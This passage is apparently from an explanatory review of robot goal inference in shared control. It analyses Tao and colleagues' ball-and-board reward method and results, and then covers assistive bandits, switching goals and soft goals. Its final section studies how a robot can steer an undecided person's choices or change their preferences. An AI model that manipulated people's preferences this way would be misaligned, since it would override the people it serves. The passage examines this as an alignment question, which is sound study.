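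Participants in the board task knew only the rough area where they felt comfortable, so getting the ball close presumably had some value to them. A reward that is the same everywhere inside an area would best describe a person who is content with the whole area. But the posterior narrows as observations accumulate, so the robot would have a growing incentive to push the ball towards one point, even though the person would be content with any point in the area.

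On a continuous board, the probability of any single point is zero. The usual solution is to count a hit anywhere within a small circle, which makes the expected reward roughly proportional to the height of the posterior at its center. *Maximum a Posteriori Estimators as a Limit of Bayes Estimators* (2016) shows that the best place for the circle doesn't always approach the highest point of the posterior as the circle shrinks. This can happen with irregular distributions, but not with a Gaussian.

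If the posterior is a single Gaussian, its peak is a best resting place under all four definitions in the table. The choice of reward still affects how the robot learns to get there. If the reward is proportional to the posterior and the standard deviation is 1 cm, the reward 5 cm from the peak is about four millionths of the reward at the peak. Moving the ball 1 cm closer raises this to about three ten-thousandths. That improvement would give a robot starting there very little to learn from, whereas a reward based on distance would give it a clear direction to follow.

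Ramachandran and Amir's result also holds only when comparing policies that depend on the current state alone, so it doesn't account for anything the robot might learn along the way. As with hindsight optimisation, the robot has no reason to let the human take over briefly to see where they move the ball. Evolutionary Value Learning changes the reward and retrains the robot when there is new evidence, but at each stage the robot still optimises the reward it has.

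### Four measurements of the ball's movement

Tao and colleagues say that a robot whose only reward is the posterior may spend a long time looking for a slope in the reward that leads towards the goal. This is a common difficulty in reinforcement learning. *MURAL* (2021) points out that a reward for success alone is zero almost everywhere, so the reward should also indicate which states might lead to success. To address this, Tao and colleagues add four features, which they calculate from the ball's trajectory.

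| Feature | What it measures | What it is meant to reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral entropy | How evenly the movement is spread across slow and fast oscillations | Where the human's behaviour is most informative |
| Visiting frequency | How much of the time the ball spends near each coordinate | Which places the human keeps returning to |
| Pace | How common each speed is | Where the human is searching carefully |
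| Acceleration | How common each acceleration is | Whether the human is reacting to danger or to a strange action by the robot |

Spectral entropy comes from signal processing. A Fourier transform describes the ball's movement as a mixture of oscillations. If the ball rocks back and forth at a steady rhythm, almost all the power is at one frequency and the entropy is near 0. If the power is spread equally over eight frequencies, the entropy is 3 bits. The usual formula multiplies each frequency's share of the power by the logarithm of that share. Tao and colleagues' formula multiplies the logarithm by the ball's coordinate instead, which is probably a misprint because the result would depend on where the origin is placed. In its usual form, spectral entropy is one number for the whole trajectory, so it can't show that one position is better than another.

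Visiting frequency has a clearer purpose, since people often return to places they like. However, the method measures it separately for x and y and then multiplies the results. Suppose the ball spends half its time in the top left corner and half in the bottom right. The frequency is then one half for left, right, top and bottom, so all four corners score a quarter, including the two that the ball never visited.

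The pace feature is based on the idea that people move the ball more slowly through promising areas. But its formula records how often each speed occurred, not where. If the ball usually moves at 5 cm a second, the robot earns a higher reward for that speed anywhere on the board. Visiting frequency already captures part of the intended idea, because a slow ball spends longer in each place.

Acceleration has a similar problem. Tao and colleagues expect gentle movement when the partners cooperate well and sharp movement when something is wrong. But the formula gives the highest score to the most common accelerations, so if the partners struggle with each other for most of a run, the accelerations from that struggle score highest.

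The last two features also depend on more than the current state. Calculating speed takes two positions and acceleration takes three, but the robot's policy receives only the current position. The same position can therefore earn different rewards depending on earlier positions that the policy doesn't receive.

Tao and colleagues also justify using the trajectory by saying that Bayesian inference follows recent observations and can't quickly return to a place the human visited long ago. But Bayes' rule retains the earlier evidence if each posterior becomes the next prior. In the 4.8 cm example, the first observation counts as much as the last. Tao and colleagues' formula uses only the current state, however, so if the robot goes back to the original prior for each update, it loses the earlier evidence. Visiting frequency would then restore some of it.

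### The reward and the training loop

The complete reward function is

$$V = \alpha P(F \mid s_t) - \eta + \sum_{m=1}^{4} \beta_m\, PH_m(s_t)$$

$PH_1$ to $PH_4$ are the four features. The designers set $\alpha$ to 10,000, the weight on spectral entropy to 1,000, and each of the other three weights to 10,000. The constant $\eta$, set to 10, determines how much of the board has a positive reward. A position where the weighted posterior and features add up to 22 has a reward of 12, and one where they add up to 7 has a reward of −3.

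Subtracting the same amount at every step doesn't change the best policy if all runs are equally long. But a run can end early if the ball falls off the board. A robot that expects to lose 3 at every remaining step would therefore do better to drop the ball, unless falling has its own penalty.

Training repeats the following steps:

1. The human and the robot move the ball together, with the robot following its current policy. The robot records the states and actions.
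2. The robot updates the posterior from the ball's positions.
3. It recalculates the four features.
4. It combines them into a new reward function.
5. PPO, the learning algorithm that failed to produce a helpful building assistant, adjusts the policy to earn more of the new reward.
6. If the human has signalled to stop, training ends. Otherwise the robot starts another round with the new policy.

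The word "evolutionary" refers to the changing reward function. Unlike evolutionary algorithms, the method doesn't breed or select among competing policies. Each round lasts up to 40 seconds. The researchers chose this limit because longer rounds could distract people and shorter ones slowed the learning.

Changing the reward during training has its own risks. Bahrpeyma (2026) reviews methods that add extra rewards to help a robot learn in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, and says it is unresolved how the speed at which a reward adapts relates to the learner's stability. *Potential-based shaping* is a safe way to add a fixed reward. The designer gives each state a number $\psi(s)$ and rewards each move by $\gamma\psi(s') - \psi(s)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Over an endless run, the discounted sum of these rewards is $-\psi(s_0)$, which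 depends only on the starting state, so they can't change which policy is best.

Tao and colleagues add their features directly instead, and the robot collects them again at every step it stays in a place. This can change where the ball ends up. Suppose the posterior gives place A a probability of 0.6 and place B 0.4, and contributes 12 to the reward at A and 8 at B. The ball has visited B more often, so visiting frequency adds 2 at A and 9 at B. If everything else is equal, B has the higher total, 17 to 14, even though A is more probable. If the designer halves the weight on visiting frequency, A has the higher total, 13 to 12.5.

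### How much of the reward comes from the human

Tao and colleagues say that their inference needs neither a list of possible targets nor the human's actions. The first half of the claim is true on the board, where the robot can consider any position as a target. But it still can't consider a goal that the coordinates don't describe, such as keeping the ball moving slowly in a circle.

Tao and colleagues' likelihood contains no robot action, so the method counts the robot's own pushes as the human's. The same error made the robot on the rail confirm its own guess. The four features also have this problem, because they all come from a ball that both partners move, although Tao and colleagues describe them as features of the human's behaviour.

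Suppose a first-time participant does nothing for the first ten seconds of a 40-second round. The robot moves the ball to one side then, and those positions make up a quarter of the data for visiting frequency. The same positions also enter the posterior, so the reward counts them twice, and PPO then trains the robot to return to a place that the robot chose.

The robot could have corrected for some of this with a model of how the board responds to each tilt, because the training loop records the robot's actions, but the posterior and the features don't use them.

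The designers' choices also influence the reward. Tao and colleagues chose the features from earlier literature and say that they tuned the weights to build "an appropriate reward function". They therefore needed some idea of what was appropriate, and no participant was in a position to judge the weights. They also chose the prior, the kernel and the size of the region with positive rewards. None of these choices specifies a target, so the method does learn something that nobody wrote down. But its formula assumes, for example, that people return to places they like and slow down near a good place. If someone avoids the middle of the board because the ball is hard to control there, the formula has no term for that reason and will treat the positions they settle for as the ones they want.

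The weighted sum is also neither the probability of a goal nor the expected value of reaching it, because it adds how common a speed was to the posterior. The posterior alone can be an expected reward if only an exact hit counts.

### What resistance and stopping can correct

The human can influence the reward by resisting the robot. If the person pulls the ball into the lower left, this adds new positions to the record. The posterior and visiting frequency then begin to shift toward that area, and after retraining the robot may help instead of pulling the other way. The method can therefore recover from a wrong early guess without anyone telling the robot what went wrong.

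Resistance works only to the extent that it moves the ball. If the human pushes left just hard enough to cancel the robot's push to the right, the ball stays where it is. The robot then records that the ball spends a lot of time there and moves slowly, and both raise its reward for staying there. If the ball has already spent ten seconds on the right, it needs more than ten seconds on the left in the same round before the left has the higher visiting frequency. If the human gets tired and stops resisting, the robot's own pushing determines the rest of the recorded states.

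The power to stop is more reliable because only the human has it. Participants could end the cooperation when they thought the ball was staying around a safe position. The robot therefore can't end the task on its own, and stopping gives some assurance that the person accepted the ball's final position. It doesn't show that the person liked that position best, since they might have stopped because they were tired of working against the robot. Stopping also can't correct a bad weight, which the participant can't see.

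The robot could learn more from this signal than it does. Suppose again that it gives a probability of 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, and that the ball has come to rest at A. If A is the goal, the person stops with probability 0.5, and if it isn't, with probability 0.05. A stop would raise the probability of A to 94%. If the person doesn't stop, the probability of A falls to

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.5}{0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.95} = 0.44$$

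and B becomes the more likely goal. In Tao and colleagues' method, a stop only ends the training. If the person lets the cooperation continue, the robot instead counts every extra second at A as a reason to keep the ball there.

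## What the ball-and-board experiment found

Tao and colleagues tested their method with 15 first-time participants, who didn't know an initial goal position or the robot's policy. Each person had to work with the robot to find a place where the ball wouldn't hit a wall or fall off the board, and could stop once the ball seemed to be staying somewhere safe.

There were two boards. One was a rectangle with walls on all four sides. The other was a square with only two walls, so the ball could roll off the open sides. On each board, Tao and colleagues compared three robots:

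- The *full method* used the posterior and the four features as its reward, and retrained its policy after each round.
- The *posterior-only* robot also retrained after each round, but without the features.
- The *fixed* robot tried to keep the ball where it started, midway between the board's two pivots, and never changed its policy.

The fixed robot is a weak baseline because it pulls against anyone who wants the ball somewhere else. Tao and colleagues did not include a robot that held its side still, so the comparison can't show whether any of the three robots was better than no help.

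### The simulation and the real arm

All the published figures come from a simulation in which two robot arms held the board, one controlled by the participant and the other by the learning program. Tao and colleagues also ran the task with a real Kinova arm and a participant who held the other side of the board. They report that the three robots ranked in the same order but the pairs took three to five times as long to converge. They used the simulation data for its "cleaner and stabler quality". The real trial supports the ranking, but it doesn't show how large the differences are outside the simulation.

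They might be different, because a person who steers a simulated arm can't feel the partner's side of the board unless the controls push back. *Follow the force* (Liu, Leib and Franklin, 2023) studied the effect of this force feedback in a similar virtual task, where a person and an artificial partner each moved one side of a board to roll a ball into a known target area. When people could feel the forces, they and the partner shared the lead more evenly. Feeling the forces improved coordination only when the person was following.

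### Measures and results

Tao and colleagues used five main measures. They calculated the first for every training round and the other four from a separate 40-second run after training, when the robot no longer updated its policy.

- *Spread* is the sum of the ball's distances from its mean position over a round. Tao and colleagues call it goal specificity, and lower is better.
- *Path length* is the total distance the ball travelled.
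- *Human effort* is the sum of the sizes of the person's actions.
- *Time near the mean* is the share of the run that the ball spent in a small circle around its mean position.
- *Agreement* is the share of actions in which the person and the robot tilted the board the same way.

| Board and robot | Spread | Path length (m) | Human effort | Time near the mean | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
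| First board, full method | 141 | 3.44 ± 0.34 | 48.66 ± 3.21 | 0.23 ± 0.06 | 0.68 ± 0.12 |
| First board, posterior-only | 165 | 4.84 ± 0.42 | 57.59 ± 4.56 | 0.16 ± 0.09 | 0.63 ± 0.19 |
| First board, fixed | 193 | 3.82 ± 0.67 | 53.79 ± 6.28 | 0.18 ± 0.07 | 0.45 ± 0.13 |
| Second board, full method | 127 | 2.14 ± 0.26 | 34.75 ± 4.69 | 0.40 ± 0.07 | 0.64 ± 0.17 |
| Second board, posterior-only | 147 | 5.15 ± 0.37 | 50.82 ± 7.15 | 0.14 ± 0.05 | 0.59 ± 0.22 |
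| Second board, fixed | 207 | 4.78 ± 0.72 | 47.04 ± 6.84 | 0.11 ± 0.06 | 0.40 ± 0.16 |

The full method had the best average on every measure on both boards. Its lead was largest on the second board, where the ball travelled less than half as far as it did with either of the other robots. Even there, the ball kept moving, at about 5 cm a second on average, and spent 60% of the time outside the small circle. On the first board, the ball's path was only 10% shorter than with the fixed robot.

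Two of the published figures are wrong. Tao and colleagues say that on the first board the full method beat the posterior-only robot's spread by 24%. They get their other three percentages by dividing the difference by the full method's own spread. For the fixed robot on the same board, for example, this gives

$$\frac{193 - 141}{141} = 37\%$$

The same calculation for the posterior-only robot gives 17%. The 24% figure is probably the difference between 165 and 141, printed as a percentage. Dividing by the smaller number also makes all the gains look larger. On the second board, the 63% gain over the fixed robot is a 39% reduction in spread when measured from the fixed robot's 207.

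The other mistake is in the full method's average time near the mean. Tao and colleagues give it as 0.305, but the average of 0.23 and 0.40 is 0.315. Neither mistake changes the ranking.

The definitions of two measures can also skew the results. Spread is a sum, not an average, so a round that ends early because the ball falls off gets a lower, and therefore better, total than a full round. The circle for time near the mean has a radius of 5% of a maximum distance that Tao and colleagues don't define. If they mean the furthest the ball strayed in that run, a robot that lets the ball wander gets a larger circle, which would make the full method's lead look smaller than it is.

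### Which differences are reliable

Tao and colleagues don't label the ± values in their table. Suppose they are standard deviations, that 15 people worked with each robot, and that the results for different robots are independent. The standard error of the difference between two averages is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{s_1^2 + s_2^2}{15}}$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the two standard deviations. On the first board, people's effort was 3.8 higher with the posterior-only robot than with the fixed one, and the standard error of this difference is 2.0, so the ratio is 1.9. Chance alone often produces ratios below about 2.

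| Comparison | Ratio, first board | Ratio, second board |
|---|---|---|
| Full method and posterior-only, path length | 10.0 | 25.8 |
| Full method and posterior-only, effort | 6.2 | 7.3 |
| Full method and posterior-only, agreement | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Posterior-only and fixed, path length | 5.0 | 1.8 |
| Posterior-only and fixed, effort | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Posterior-only and fixed, agreement | 3.0 | 2.7 |

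On these assumptions, the features clearly shortened the ball's path and reduced people's effort, but they may not have improved agreement. If the ± values are already standard errors, every ratio is about a quarter as large, and only the ratios for the two differences in path length between the full method and the posterior-only robot stay above 2.

The calculation would also change if the same 15 people used all three robots, because we should then compare each person's results with their own results on the other robots. The order would matter too, since beginners improve with practice. Tao and colleagues don't give the order in their description of the set-up. If most people used the full method last, practice could explain some of its lead.

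Liu and colleagues had only 11 participants but could draw firmer conclusions about their task. Each person completed 480 successful trials with artificial partners, in blocks of 60. Block order was random for each person, and the statistical tests compared people with themselves. People were slow at the start of each new block but quickly sped up, so even practised participants needed time to get used to a different partner.

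### More agreement but more work

The posterior-only robot did worse than the fixed robot on two measures. The ball travelled 27% further on the first board and 8% further on the second, and people worked 7% and 8% harder. But the posterior-only robot agreed with people more often, and its spread was lower during training.

Path length and spread measure different kinds of movement, so one can be large while the other is small. A ball that rocks between two points 2 cm apart, taking one second each way, travels 80 cm in 40 seconds but is never more than 1 cm from its mean position. A ball that spends 20 seconds in one place and then 20 seconds in another 10 cm away travels only 10 cm, but it is always about 5 cm from its mean position.

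A robot can agree with a person more often and still require more effort from them, because agreement counts the direction of each tilt and ignores its size. Suppose a person tilts the board ten times with each of two robots. The first robot agrees with six of the tilts, which need a strength of 1 each, but the person needs a strength of 4 to overcome the robot on each of the other four. Agreement is 0.6 and total effort is 22. The second robot agrees with four tilts, which also need a strength of 1 each, and the other six need a strength of 2 each. Agreement is lower, at 0.4, but total effort is also lower, at 16.

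Tao and colleagues explain the results similarly. While people were still getting used to the board, the posterior-only robot treated the latest ball positions as their goal. When they later moved towards the place they had settled on, the robot couldn't follow, and they had to keep correcting it. With the fixed robot, people adapted to its behaviour or even let go of the controls. Letting go takes no effort, and it counts as disagreement in the agreement measure because only one partner is acting. People's lower effort with the fixed robot may therefore mean that they gave up, rather than that the robot helped them.

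This explanation fits the training rounds better than the final run. By the final run, the posterior-only robot had stopped learning, so it acted on its estimate from the end of training rather than following the latest positions. If that was a poor estimate of where people wanted the ball, they had to work against the robot for 40 seconds.

The estimate could have been poor because the robot learned from its own early pushes to pull to the right, so the person had to keep pulling the ball back. In that case, the robot would have attributed its own movements to the person. Tao and colleagues' explanation is instead that the robot gave too much weight to the person's early movements. The ball's positions alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, but the recorded actions might be.

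A third possibility is that the fixed robot was easier to get used to because it always pulled towards the same place. People can adjust to unhelpful assistance. In *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance* (Aronson and Short, 2024), people in a public place managed to steer a robot to pick up a cup even though its assistance pulled towards the wrong goals. In a separate computer game with 24 participants, people described changing their strategies to suit the level of assistance.

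But a partner whose behaviour changes isn't necessarily harder to work with. In *Human adaptation to human-robot shared control*, Amirshirzad and Oztop (2018) ran a four-day experiment with 20 people on a ball-balancing task. People learned faster when the robot shared control than when they steered it themselves, even though the robot kept changing its behaviour based on its estimates of their goal. The posterior-only robot's changes may therefore have been a problem because of where they pulled the ball, rather than because its behaviour changed.

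The full method also computes its posterior and features from the positions of a ball that both partners moved, so the robot's influence alone doesn't explain why this method did so much better. One possible reason is that visiting frequency covers the whole round, so a few recent positions have less effect on the reward.

The same feature also makes the full method's results harder to interpret. It rewards the robot for keeping the ball where it has already spent a lot of time, which is close to what the two measures, spread and time near the mean, capture. The full method would therefore tend to score well on both even if it had not found a place the person liked.

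Effort and agreement are better evidence. People did the least work with the full method and agreed with it at least as often as with the others, which suggests that they accepted where it held the ball. If they had disliked the position, they would probably have resisted, as they seem to have done with the fixed robot.

### The mean position is not the human's goal

Tao and colleagues define the "goal position" as the ball's mean position in a round. All their measurements of closeness to the goal are therefore distances from that mean. The robot's actions also affect the mean, so it may differ from where the person wanted the ball.

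| What the ball does | Mean position | Average distance from the mean | Average distance from where the person wants it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocks between 1 cm left and 1 cm right of the centre | Centre | 1 cm | 6 cm |
| Rocks between 3 cm and 9 cm left of the centre | 6 cm left | 3 cm | 3 cm |

The first run has the lower spread, although the ball is never within 5 cm of the right place. The experiment measured whether the pair converged, but not whether they converged on what the person wanted.

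The ball's mean position is some indirect evidence of what people wanted. It moved away from the starting point with both learning robots and stayed closer with the fixed robot. On the second board, the mean position moved towards the lower left, which Tao and colleagues interpret as people looking for a safe corner. The learning robots therefore didn't just hold the ball where it started. But the ball ended up in different places with different robots, so either people were content with several places or the robot helped determine which one they settled on.

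Low effort and high agreement can't settle this, because people may go along with a robot that is pursuing a goal they didn't choose. In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017), participants used a joystick to help a robot arm clear two bottles from a table. After they said which bottle they wanted it to take first, the researchers programmed it to favour the other one. A participant who gave in would have had little reason to push against the robot and would have agreed with it on nearly every movement. By Tao and colleagues' measures, this would look like successful cooperation.

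Tao and colleagues had no stated preference or known target to compare with the ball's final position. The bottle researchers had asked people for their preference beforehand, so they could tell when someone had given in. In *Human Sensorimotor Model Adaptation to Account for Robot Accuracy and Speed Augmentation* (2026), the system generated each target, so the researchers knew where people were trying to go.

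## When the human has not settled on a target

The participants in the ball-and-board trial started with only a general goal, and the ball ended up in different places with different robots. How a robot should interpret this depends on why the person has not settled on a target. For one person, each resting place may have a fixed value that they discover only by trying it. Another may already know what they like and be content with several places. A third may have had a target and changed it.

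Suppose a human pushes a ball along a rail and the robot can see every push. The robot assumes that the human wants one particular end and pushes towards it with probability 0.8, so each push multiplies the odds on that end by 4. Someone who is still discovering which end is good might push left five times, decide that the left end feels unsafe, and turn back. By the fifth push, the robot is 99.9% sure that the person wants the left end, although they were only trying it out.

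Someone who wanted the left end and then changed their mind could make the same pushes. In that case the robot was right at first, but its belief is now out of date, and five pushes to the right only bring that belief back to 50%.

Someone who is content with either end might push at random. After 20 random pushes, the robot has about an even chance of being more than 99% sure of one end. Its model doesn't include a person who likes both, so it interprets four extra pushes in one direction as a preference, even when they happen by chance. The designer can fix this by adding "either end" as a third candidate, under which both pushes are equally likely. After 12 pushes to the left and 8 to the right, a robot that began with equal probabilities would then give "either end" 84%.

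### Helping someone who is still learning

The assistive multi-armed bandit models someone who learns by trying. Chan and colleagues illustrate it with a person arranging a desk. A multi-armed bandit is a repeated choice among options whose average rewards are unknown, like a row of slot machines. In the assistive version, the human requests an option, the robot carries out either that option or a different one, and only the human sees the reward.

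The usual measure of failure is *regret*, the reward that the pair loses by not choosing the best option every time:

$$\bar R(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (\mu^* - \mu_{a_t})$$

Here $\mu^*$ is the average reward of the best option and $\mu_{a_t}$ is that of the option the robot carried out in round $t$.

If the person already knows the best option and requests it more often than any other, the robot can simply carry out the most frequent request, and the expected regret stays below a fixed limit however long they continue. If the person is still learning which option is best, the same rule can leave the pair stuck with an inferior one. For example, if the better of two desk layouts happens to work badly on the one day the person tries it, they may keep requesting the other and never find out that the bad day was unusual.

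Chan and colleagues prove that a fairly weak condition is enough to avoid this. The person has to request the option with the best average so far more often than any other. The robot can then carry out the most frequent request most of the time, while still trying every option itself now and then, less and less often but without ever stopping. These trials correct for the person's bad luck, and the average regret per round falls to zero. The guarantee only covers the long run, so it is of little use to someone who works with a robot for a few minutes.

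A person who learns better alone can be harder to help. Suppose each option either succeeds or fails, and the person follows a rule called win-stay, lose-shift. They request the same option again if it succeeded and a different one at random if it failed. This is a poor way to learn, because a single failure drives the person away from the best option. But the robot can infer from each request whether the previous option succeeded. It can then choose based on those results instead of following the requests, and do as well as if it had seen the rewards itself. A person who averages over many rounds will often repeat a request after a failure, so the robot learns less from each request.

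Chan and colleagues also give a lower limit on how much information the requests must contain about which option is best. If each of $N$ options is equally likely to be the best, and the robot picks a wrong one with probability at most $f$, the requests must contain at least $(1-f)\log_2 N - 1$ bits. With four options and an error rate of 10%, that is 0.8 bits. If a person's requests contain less than this, no robot can keep its error rate to 10%, however well the person chooses.

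Tests of these results used simulated humans, four options and 50 rounds. A neural network learned to assist each kind of human. The table shows the change in total reward compared with the human choosing alone.

| How the simulated human chooses | Robot has the correct model | Robot assumes the human knows the best option |
|---|---|---|
| Usually the best average so far | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
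| In proportion to the chance that an option is best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours options that might turn out well | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index, a near-optimal rule | −0.71 | −1.50 |

When the robot had the right model of the human, the win-stay, lose-shift human had a regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best human working alone. The near-optimal human did slightly worse with help. Chan and colleagues attribute this to imperfect training, since a robot that copied every request would have done no harm. Across the different kinds of human, regret was lower when the first five requests revealed more about the best option (a correlation of −0.82).

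The last column is more worrying for practical use. When the robot assumed that the human already knew the best option, four of the five humans did worse than they did with no robot. A wrong model of how the human learns could also do harm. The human who usually chose the option with the best average so far gained only when the robot had exactly the right model.

In another version, the robot chose in each round whether to act or let the human act. It learned to try the options evenly at first, then let the person choose and watch, and finally repeat the option that seemed best. It tried the options evenly only when its model included learning. A robot on the board could similarly roll the ball to several places before letting the person take over. However, the bandit has no state that carries over from round to round, while a ball has to roll through one place to reach another. The simulated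 humans also followed much simpler rules than people do.

### Allowing for a change of goal

When the goal itself can change, the robot needs an extra step before it applies Bayes' rule. It first moves some probability from each goal to the others:

$$b_{t+1}(g) \propto P(a_t \mid s_t, g) \sum_{g'} P(g \mid g')\, b_t(g')$$

$P(g \mid g')$ is the probability that the person now wants $g$ if they wanted $g'$ a step ago. If this probability is 1 when $g = g'$ and 0 otherwise, the formula reduces to the ordinary update.

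Suppose a robot is 99% sure that someone is making salad rather than a dessert. The person then fetches chocolate, an action with probability 0.05 if the goal is salad and 0.8 if it is dessert.

| Belief in salad | Goal is fixed | 10% chance of switching either way |
|---|---|---|
| Before the action | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| After allowing for a switch | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| After seeing the chocolate | 0.86 | 0.34 |

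The difference grows with the length of the task. The fixed-goal robot becomes more certain of salad with every salad step, so it needs more and more evidence to favor dessert. The other robot never begins a step with more than 90% probability on salad, so one piece of chocolate is always enough to make dessert the more likely goal.

This also makes the robot easier to mislead. If the person picked up the chocolate by mistake and then returns to the salad with an action that has the opposite likelihoods, the robot's belief in salad goes back up to 0.90, but by then it may have fetched something for a dessert the person didn't want.

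The right switching probability depends on how often the robot updates its estimate of the goal. In *Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation* (Huang, Mun and colleagues, 2025), the robot tracks a person's wrist 30 times a second and assumes a 99% chance that the goal stays the same from one update to the next. Taken literally, this means that people change goals every 3.3 seconds on average. The robot compensates by waiting until it has been more than 80% sure of a goal for two seconds before concluding that the person is working there.

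In one assembly task, the person lines up pairs of connectors in any order and the robot pushes them together. The robot tracks the person's goals at more than one level. The lower level is the place the person is reaching for, and the level above it is whether they want to work separately or guide the robot by hand to repair a failed connection. If the robot thinks the person wants to guide it, it moves towards their hand. It also checks for signs that the hand is going somewhere else, and turns back if it finds them.

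Ten people used four versions of the system, six times each.

| System | Time | Human's energy | Failed connections per trial | Trust, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate work only | 103 s | Not applicable | 1.84 | 2.6 |
| Hand guidance only | 64 s | 31.8 J | 0 | 3.4 |
| Both | 171 s | 13.4 J | 0 | 3.5 |
| Both, with the further check | 167 s | 8.9 J | 0 | 4.0 |

The two combined systems were the slowest, but people spent much less energy with them than when guiding the robot throughout. The further check helped most when the robot had misread the person. In trials with at least one such mistake, it cut the person's energy use from 20.5 to 9.3 joules. None of the four systems tracked the person while assuming a fixed goal, so the study doesn't show how much the switching probability contributed.

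A robot can look for signs in the person's movement that they have switched targets, instead of assuming a fixed probability of switching. *GUIDER 2.0* (Contreras, Chiou and colleagues, 2026) trained a neural network to do this from the last three seconds of a robot's motion under human control. When the network detects a switch, the system gives less weight to the target it had considered most likely. On test data, the network detected within half a second 96.9% of switches between places to drive to and 99.1% of switches between objects to grasp. The training data came from simulations in which a language model chose each new target and gave a reason for it. In 20 recordings of a real robot arm, the new system settled on the correct grasp an average of 1.73 seconds earlier than the old one, but it was earlier in only 65% of the recordings.

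All these methods shift probability among the goals on a list, but the list may also need to change. Someone who has just opened an oven is much more likely to want to put food in it than they were a minute ago. Fu and colleagues therefore use a language model to propose new goals throughout the task. In their formulation, a fixed list is the special case in which the robot proposes goals only once, at the start.

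### Which earlier steps still count

After the human changes goals, the robot also needs to know which finished steps are still useful. Chopped vegetables can go in a stew as well as a salad, so a robot that ignores all the earlier steps will repeat work. If it instead assumes that every earlier step serves the new goal, it will look for a recipe that doesn't exist. *I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem in a cooking task where the human and the robot take turns.

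Their robot keeps up to three subsets of the human's past actions, each of which fits at least one known recipe. If none of them fits any recipe once a new action is added, the robot infers that the goal has changed. It then discards past actions, starting with the least general, until the rest fit a recipe together with the new action. Suppose someone has fetched a bowl, a spoon and kale, and then adds chocolate. The robot drops the kale, which few recipes use, and keeps the bowl and the spoon, which could be for a parfait. Like the earlier cooking planner, it then favours general actions.

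The simulations covered all 870 ordered pairs of 30 recipes, three times each. Without mistakes, a run took 28.7 steps on average. One simulated human kept the same goal, one switched once at a random point, and one switched once and also made a mistake in 10% of steps. The main comparison was with a method that uses the switching update above and chooses its actions based only on the latest human action. Two other methods, which plan for informative human actions but assume a fixed goal, served as reference points.

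When the human kept one goal, the new method and the switching update both stopped making wrong guesses about halfway through, earlier than the other two. When the human switched goals, the new method identified the new goal sooner than the switching update, was right more often and wasted fewer steps, whether or not the human made mistakes. In a demonstration with a real robot, one of the researchers switched from a berry smoothie to a fruit parfait by putting yogurt in a glass instead of the blender. The new method detected the change quickly, while the comparison method had difficulty identifying the new goal until the final step.

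The design favours a method that looks for contradictions, because the robot has a list of every recipe and many ways to make each one, nobody can repeat an action or wait, and each simulated person switches recipes at most once. Even so, if the old and new recipes share their next few steps, the robot can't detect the switch until those steps are over. On the board, every sequence of positions is possible for every target, so the robot would have to judge how unlikely a movement is instead of checking whether it fits.

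### Firm, soft and absent goals

People also differ in how strongly they hold a goal. Rysbek, Oh and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Robots Taking Initiative in Collaborative Object Manipulation* by having pairs of people carry a tray to one of three places. Each person privately received one of three instructions. People with a firm goal ("hard" in the paper) had to bring the tray to a particular place. Those with a soft goal preferred a place but could give way if their partner resisted, and those with no goal followed. Sixteen people formed 24 pairs, and they could not talk, gesture or make eye contact.

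Each handle had its own force sensor, so the researchers could measure each person's contribution. They multiplied the person's force by the handle's velocity in the direction of that force. A positive result meant the person was helping the movement, and a negative result meant they were resisting it.

Pairs settled on a direction fastest when both people knew the destination. Otherwise, one partner with a firm goal usually shortened the negotiation, unless the other wanted to go somewhere else. When one person had no goal, pairs took longer to agree if the other's goal was soft than if it was firm, so an undemanding partner doesn't always make agreement quicker. Pairs with conflicting soft goals were the least predictable. Some people gave up their goal almost at once, others pulled hard, and in one run both resisted before one conceded.

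Suppose a person with a soft goal pulls left for a second, feels the robot resist, and then walks with it to the right for five seconds. A robot that counts every second equally will conclude that the person wanted to go right. But the first second is better evidence of what they wanted, since the next five mostly show that they were willing to give way. The robot would have to estimate how firmly the person holds the goal as well as what the goal is. It could test this by pulling the other way and checking whether the person still resists, but if the goal is soft, the pull may change which way they go.

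### Help or manipulation

A robot can influence what an undecided person chooses without using force. In *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Pandya, Huang and colleagues, 2018), 52 people chose among six simulated slot machines 30 times. Each time, they stated a choice, saw a program's suggestion, and could then change their mind. They switched to the suggested machine only about 4% of the time, but their later choices and their results differed depending on which program had advised them. Two programs performed almost equally well alone, with regrets of 22 and 23, yet people did about 6 points better with the first. A designer who counted only accepted suggestions would have missed nearly all of this influence.

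Such influence is easiest to justify as help when the person is still learning. If each option has a fixed value to them, a robot that shows them more options changes what they know but not what they care about. They can end up better off by their own standards, as most of the simulated humans did when the robot modelled their learning correctly. If someone really is content with several places, the robot also does no harm by choosing the one where the ball is easiest to hold.

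The argument is harder if the robot can change the preferences themselves. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this by making the goal parameter $\theta$ part of what the robot's actions can change:

$$T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

The designer then has to decide which version of the person should judge the result. Suppose a robot can hold a ball on the left or the right of a board for ten minutes. At first the person scores each minute on the left 5 and each minute on the right 2. After the ball has spent one minute on the right, their taste changes, and from then on they score each minute on the right 9 and each minute on the left 2.

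| Whose preferences count | Left | Right | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's at the start | 50 | 20 | Left |
| The person's at each moment | 50 | 2 + 81 = 83 | Right |
| The person's at the end | 50 | 90 | Right |

The same scores could describe someone who came to enjoy an unfamiliar position or someone who got worn down and stopped caring about the other one. Carroll and colleagues say of their own examples that a different story can make the same influence seem welcome or objectionable without changing the mathematics.

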